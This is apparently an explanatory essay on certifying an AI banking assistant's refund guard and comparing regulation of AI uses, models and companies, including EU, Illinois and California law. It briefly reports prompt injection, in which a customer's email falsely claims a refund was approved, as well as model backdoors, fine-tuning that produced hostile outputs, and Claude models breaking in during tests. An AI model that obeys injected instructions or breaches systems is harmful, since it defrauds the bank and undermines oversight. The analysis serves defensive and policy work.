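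Suppose the bank allows automatic refunds of up to £50 each and £5,000 a day. If $R$ is the total paid so far today, the wrapper pays a refund of $a$ pounds only if

$$0 < a \le 50 \quad\text{and}\quad R + a \le 5{,}000,$$

and then adds $a$ to $R$. The total starts each day at zero, and no permitted payment can take it above £5,000, so it never exceeds the limit. This holds for every email anyone could write, including emails that no tester thought of. It also holds if the model has a backdoor or the host replaces the model overnight.

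The certifier still has to check some premises. If £4,960 has already been paid and the wrapper handles two £40 refund requests at the same time, both may pass the check before either changes the total, and the bank would then pay £5,040. The wrapper has to complete the check and payment for one request before it starts another. The assistant must have no other way to send money, and any change to the limits must void the certificate. These are familiar problems in banking software, and a competent examiner can settle them by reading and testing a few hundred lines of code.

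A certificate for this guard could state that automatic refunds never exceed £5,000 a day, but not that each refund was deserved. For that, the wrapper also has to find two identical charges, and its result is only as reliable as the bank's records. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same weakness in self-driving cars, where a perfect safety check is useless if the car perceives the road incorrectly. The bank is better off than the carmaker because its records don't come from an AI. But if the wrapper used a language model to read photographs of receipts, the guard would depend on the kind of component it was supposed to control.

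The limit can also delay honest customers, who have to wait for a member of staff once refunds reach £5,000, whether or not those refunds were genuine. The guard does not protect against false statements in the replies. The bank could add another language model to check them, but as Bloomfield and Rushby point out, nobody can feasibly show that two such systems fail independently. Both models may misread the same confusing email.

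### Certifying a narrower use

Where no simple guard exists, a certifier can limit the certificate to fewer situations. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a driverless shuttle bus. It needs AI to recognise pedestrians on public roads but not on its own fenced track, where a conventional safety system may be enough.

The bank could let the assistant reply only to customers who log in, choose "I was charged twice" from a menu and identify the charge. Staff would answer everything else. If the assistant then handled 500 cases a day, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean at most one false reply every 200 days on average, instead of one every ten days. The mix of cases would also change less, so the test results would stay valid for longer.

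A menu enforces the boundary reliably because ordinary software can check which option the customer chose. If a language model decided which emails were about double charges, its mistakes would let other emails in, and the certificate would have to cover those mistakes too. But with the narrower use, the assistant no longer helps customers who have other problems, and helping them may have been the bank's reason for buying a general-purpose system.

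### Adding up the bounds

A certifier can also set a limit for each component and add the limits together. If component $i$ causes a failure in at most a share $b_i$ of cases, then together the components cause failures in at most

$$b_1 + b_2 + \dots + b_k$$

of cases, whether or not their failures are independent. Suppose the bank's records wrongly show a double charge in at most one refund in 100,000, and the wrapper approves a refund it shouldn't in at most one in a million. Then at most 11 automatic refunds in a million are wrong. At 150 refunds a day, that is about one every 20 months. The model doesn't appear in the sum, because the wrapper checks everything the model requests. If each limit has 95% confidence, both hold with at least 90% confidence. The sum covers only the failures on the list, however, so a conflict between two components that nobody foresaw would be extra.

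The replies have no such wrapper, so the model has to stay in the sum. Priami offers a way to reuse old evidence when the bank changes one part of the system. For each layer $i$, a number $\eta_i$ limits how much the probabilities of its results can differ between two inputs that should be equivalent. If $\varepsilon_0$ is the initial difference between the old and new instructions, the probability of any outcome $A$ that the observer can recognise changes by at most

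$$\left|P_{\text{new}}(A) - P_{\text{old}}(A)\right| \le \varepsilon_0 + \eta_1 + \dots + \eta_k.$$

If the old assistant gave a false refund deadline in at most 0.1% of replies and the right-hand side is 0.4%, the new one does so in at most 0.5%. The bank would know this without retesting the whole system.

Measuring the individual numbers takes many samples, though. If a reply can only be right or wrong, Priami's formula requires about 10 million replies to each of two wordings of an instruction to compare them to within 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence. A margin of one percentage point requires about 100,000 replies to each. The samples also cover only the pairs that somebody tested, but $\eta_i$ has to hold for every equivalent pair, including wordings no one has thought of. Priami demonstrated the method on six small sorting programs with probabilities he had assigned himself,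 and has not yet tried it on a language model. The method also requires the model to stay unchanged while the bank samples it, which a bank that rents its model can't ensure.

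## Whether rules should apply to models, applications or companies

A bank that rents its AI model depends on its supplier's choices, which no certificate for the bank's own software covers. Lawmakers can respond in three ways. They can regulate uses of AI, so that the bank is responsible for a refund whether a clerk or a model requested it. They can regulate models, so that a developer has to test a model before any bank connects it to other systems. Or they can regulate the developer as a company, including how its staff use unreleased models.

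### The case for regulating uses

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue that most rules should apply to uses of AI and their consequences. Over the past decade, lawmakers designed their tools for task-specific systems. Wang and colleagues describe four differences that make those tools a poor fit for general-purpose ones:

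- General-purpose systems have no shared purpose. Systems for hiring, lending and tenant screening all help someone decide about a person, so one law can deal with unfair or unexplained decisions in all three. A model that writes children's stories, legal documents and program code raises different concerns in each case.
- They are harder to evaluate, because nobody trained them for one particular task.
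- They raise legal problems that task-specific systems mostly didn't, in areas such as copyright, defamation and the control of biological weapons. Each area has its own experts and precedents.
- Many companies share the work of building them. The developer of a loan classifier usually knows what the bank will do with it, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee most uses, and courts seldom hold anyone liable for harm they couldn't foresee.

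Wang and colleagues cite a New Mexico bill that would make developers disclose the "factors in the data" behind an output. The bank could easily list the factors its loan classifier uses, such as income and existing debts, but nobody could write such a list for a letter its assistant generates.

Because the uses of a general-purpose model have little in common, rules on the model itself tend to rely on technical features, such as its size or the amount of computing used to train it. Wang and colleagues call such rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Companies can also get around rules based on such features. When EU law restricted crops altered with recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be just as risky.

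### What an evaluator can measure

The argument about evaluation is the most important of the four for auditors. To test the loan classifier, the bank can set aside some past loans before training and compare the classifier's predictions with whether the borrowers repaid. This test has a clear target, and it has a defined scope because the application form limits what the classifier can receive. It is also reproducible, because anyone with the same loans and the same measure should get the same score.

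Wang and colleagues argue that general-purpose models lose all three properties. Developers train them to predict text, so evaluators have no obvious task to test. Evaluators instead measure broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions that look nothing like the bank's emails. The possible inputs are unlimited. The same model also behaves differently depending on how each customer prompts and fine-tunes it, so evaluators who make different but reasonable choices can get different results.

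The contrast is slightly overstated. The bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so even the classifier's test is incomplete. And some tests of general-purpose models do have a clear target, such as whether a model can break into a particular computer.

Regulating the application also solves only part of the evaluator's problem. An evaluator can judge the bank's refunds by checking whether the customer paid twice. But the assistant's letters can still vary enormously, even though their purpose is now known. Rules on uses therefore work best for the parts of an assistant that resemble a task-specific system.

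If 1,000 banks rent the same faulty model, a rule on uses makes each bank responsible for a fault that none of them can correct. Wang and colleagues accept that developers should bear some responsibility for what happens downstream, because they are few and control the core components.

### When rules on models make sense

Wang and colleagues would allow rules based on a model's technical properties only as a last resort, under three conditions:

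1. Rules on uses and consequences are demonstrably impractical for the risk in question.
2. The risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself.
3. The benefits of the rule outweigh its harms.

One candidate is a rule requiring image generators to have filters against fake intimate pictures of real people. Such pictures do immediate damage and are hard to remove, so punishing the person who made them comes too late for the victim. A false refund of £50 doesn't meet the first condition, because ordinary payment rules can deal with it.

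People who favour rules on models base their case on much larger harms. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, makes perhaps the strongest case. They argue that dangerous abilities can appear without the developer expecting them, that nobody can reliably prevent misuse of a model once it is in use, and that its abilities can spread quickly when others copy, steal or download it. If all this is true, a rule that applies only after someone has misused the model comes too late. A developer can test a model before release, but no authority can inspect every later use, especially when the weights have been published and nobody can recall them.

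Wang and colleagues accept much of this. They treat catastrophic harm, such as AI-assisted biological attacks, as a reason to act in advance. But their conditions are in tension. They say that catastrophic risks are hard to quantify because there is little or no historical evidence, which helps to meet the first condition, but in explaining the second they require the harm to be "plausible and evidence-based". The conditions don't say how much evidence is enough, so a regulator could wait for strong evidence until the disaster happens, or act early against a danger that doesn't exist.

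Their objection to technical thresholds is stronger. A limit on training computation misses small models that spread misinformation and catches harmless large ones, such as those that model the climate. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler answer in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that regulators should use such a limit as a first filter to decide which models to examine more closely, and should base any safeguards on that examination. This answers the complaint about harmless large models quite well, since their developers would face little more than an assessment. It doesn't help with dangerous small models, because they fall below the limit.

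Wang and colleagues also recommend looking beyond AI for ways to prevent harm. They describe a "risk chain", the steps from intention to harm. Someone who wants to release a pathogen needs knowledge, biological materials, a laboratory and time. Regulators should identify the barriers at each step, check which ones existing rules rely on, and ask whether AI weakens them. If a model makes the knowledge easier to get but the attacker still lacks materials, controls on materials may do more good than controls on text. But a model might also suggest ways to use materials that nobody controls.

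This approach is less reassuring for cyberattacks, because an attacker can carry out most of the chain on a computer. It suits the bank's refunds very well, since the bank can put one barrier before the payment and another before the withdrawal.

### The case for regulating companies

Rules on models and rules on uses can both miss what happens inside the company developing a model. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. The attack on Hugging Face and the three break-ins by Claude models support this point. All of these happened during tests, when no customer was using an application, and a rule that applied only on release might not have covered them.

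Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan developed this into a regulatory proposal in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They argue that many duties should depend on a characteristic of the company, such as its spending on AI research, rather than on the properties of one model. This approach works well for models with a wide range of outputs, because the regulator examines how the company finds and handles risks and doesn't need a list of everything its models can write. It also works when a model changes, since the company's duties continue from one version to the next.

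Regulating companies works less well across the stack, because the layers belong to different companies. Even an excellent review of the model's developer won't reveal a missing check in the bank's wrapper. Company-level rules also give no protection against a small group that downloads published weights and removes the model's refusals.

### What current law requires

No major law is based consistently on one position. The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems depend on how a system is used, so they cover the bank's loan classifier but probably not its assistant. The Act also has separate rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025.

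Under those rules, a provider must document its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. Providers of free, openly licensed models are exempt from some of this. If training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The provider must then also test the model against attacks, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

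The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order the provider to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Illinois considers both the model and the company when deciding which developers to regulate. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, applies its main duties only to developers that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations and have annual revenue above \$500 million, including affiliated companies. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe Illinois as the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety duties on large developers, and the first to require an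 annual independent audit.

From 1 January 2028, these developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. An auditor must check each year whether they have complied. The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, but may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General.

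This is a significant advance on voluntary audits, but the developer writes much of the standard itself. The framework has to describe how the developer sets its thresholds for dangerous abilities, but the Act doesn't fix those thresholds. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company followed its framework even if the thresholds in it were weak. The Act also doesn't state what level of assurance the audit must provide. And because the audit requirement depends on revenue, not investment, a start-up could raise billions, train a very large model and avoid the audit as long as it and its affiliates had little revenue.

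The penalties are small for companies of this size. The Illinois Attorney General can seek up to \$1 million for a first violation and \$3 million for each later one. For a company with a turnover of \$20 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be \$600 million, or 200 times the Illinois maximum for a later violation.

California has taken nearly the opposite approach to audits. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) already required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but not to hire an auditor. Two laws of 9 September 2026 regulate the auditors instead. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which must show expertise and independence to earn the title. The law expressly doesn't require any developer to use one. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's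 author, describes the scheme as voluntary.

SB 813 may still matter in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. This gives developers a reason to commission an audit, but the injured person can still argue that the auditor missed the problem.

From January 2029, under the companion law summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only auditors on a public register may offer or conduct the AI audits the law covers. An auditor who breaks the rules can lose that registration, and the agency can refer the case to the Attorney General. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The summary of the final law mentions only a ban on job negotiations during the audit, which is much weaker than the waiting period Brundage and colleagues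 want. California's register is a modest step towards the non-profit body they also propose, which would set standards for auditors and could revoke their accreditation, as a similar body already does for the auditors of U.S. listed companies.

Illinois will require audits but will not license auditors. California will regulate auditors, though it will not require audits, and its register will become compulsory a year after the first Illinois audits begin.

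The federal government has relied on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These duties apply to companies, including Nvidia, which supplies the chips and drivers, so they reach further down the stack than rules on models do. But nobody can enforce the accord in court. Illinois lets developers comply through an equivalent federal rule if that rule requires independent audits, and a voluntary accord is unlikely to qualify.

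| Rule | Who is covered | What they must show | To whom | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers that offer such models in the EU, with extra duties above $10^{25}$ operations | Documentation, copyright policy and training summary; with extra duties, also tests, risk reduction and serious incidents | The Commission, companies that build on the model, the public | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restriction or withdrawal of the model |
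| Illinois Act | Mainly developers above $10^{26}$ operations and \$500 million in revenue | A safety framework, an annual audit, serious incidents within 72 hours | State emergency agency, Attorney General, the public | Up to \$1 million, then \$3 million per violation |
| California SB 53 | Mainly large developers, by the same thresholds | A safety framework, reports on new models, serious incidents | State emergency office, the public | Up to \$1 million per violation |
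| California SB 813 | Auditors who want state designation | Expertise, methods and independence | Government Operations Agency, Legislature | Loss of designation |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who offers or conducts covered AI audits | Registration, independence, a signed report | Government Operations Agency, the audited company | Removal from the register, referral to the Attorney General |
| White House accord | Six signatory companies | Internal controls, an external auditor, a board committee | A person whom Trump said he would name | None in law |

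### Who answers for one £50 refund

Suppose the assistant accepted the stranger's claim that the bank had already approved his refund, and the wrapper paid him £50 without checking for a duplicate charge. The stranger committed fraud and owes the money back, but the bank may never find him.

Under rules on uses, the bank is accountable for the payment. A regulator would ask whether the bank had reasonable controls against false refunds, as it would if a clerk had believed the email. This is sensible under the principle Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar, set out in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), that the law should often place a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. The bank could have done so with a simple check in its own software.

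The refund alone probably doesn't break any rules on models. The Illinois Act concerns single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than \$1 billion in damage, and the bank limits its automatic refunds to £5,000 a day. The developer's duty under EU law to inform customers is more relevant. If the developer had told the bank that 0.2% of injected instructions succeed, one success would be consistent with its statement. If it had hidden a much higher rate, the Commission could fine the developer, but the bank would still have to rely on its contract or on other law to recover the £50.

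Under rules on companies, one false refund is weak evidence that a company broke them. But if 300 false refunds followed a change to the host's servers, an auditor could examine how the host tested the change and why nobody noticed the problem. An auditor examining the bank in the same way might find that no manager was responsible for the refund rules.

Fine-tuning makes all three answers less certain. Suppose the bank had trained the model further on old emails and staff replies, most of which granted a refund. An expert now sends the stranger's email 1,000 times to the original model and 1,000 times to the bank's version. The original requests a refund twice, and the bank's version does so 40 times. The share of the requests that the fine-tuning added is

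$$\frac{0.040 - 0.002}{0.040} = 95\%.$$

Assigning 95% of the loss to the bank's fine-tuning and 5% to the developer would be a mistake. The same method would assign 100% to the missing check in the wrapper, because that check would have stopped every one of these payments. It would also assign 100% to the stranger's paragraph if the model never requested a refund without it. The three shares add up to 295%. The calculation can show that a cause mattered, but deciding who pays requires a law or contract.

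The expert also needs the exact original model, which the host may have withdrawn. Wang and colleagues expect such investigations to make court cases longer and more expensive, and no one would pay for one in a dispute over £50.

Legal thresholds based on computation are a poor guide to how much fine-tuning changes a model. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original was trained on 15 trillion tokens and the bank fine-tunes it on 10 million, the bank uses roughly one part in 1.5 million of the original computation. Yet when Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code in 2025, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to a selected set of unrelated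 questions about 20% of the time.

The Illinois Act has the opposite problem. It counts both the original training and later fine-tuning toward its threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. Read literally, this might make a large bank a frontier developer if it lightly fine-tunes a model above that threshold, and the bank would then have to commission an annual audit of catastrophic risk. The legislature probably did not intend this, but the wording is open to dispute.

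In U.S. product liability law, the supplier of a component generally isn't responsible for the finished product unless the component was defective or the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it. Product liability mostly concerns injuries and damaged property, so a purely financial loss like this one would usually fall under contract law. The distinction between supplying a component and helping to integrate it is still useful here. If the developer's engineers helped the bank write the assistant's instructions and tool descriptions, the developer can less easily claim that it only supplied a part.

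Wang and colleagues argue that nobody can cleanly separate a model from the product once another company has fine-tuned or integrated the model. Their argument is persuasive for fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, but too strong for a wrapper, which an auditor can test with the model removed.

The bank can also change its legal role even if the model stays the same. Wang and colleagues note that under the EU AI Act, a company that changes a system's purpose can legally become its provider. If the bank began using the assistant's summaries to help decide on loans, it could take on the duties of a provider of a high-risk system.
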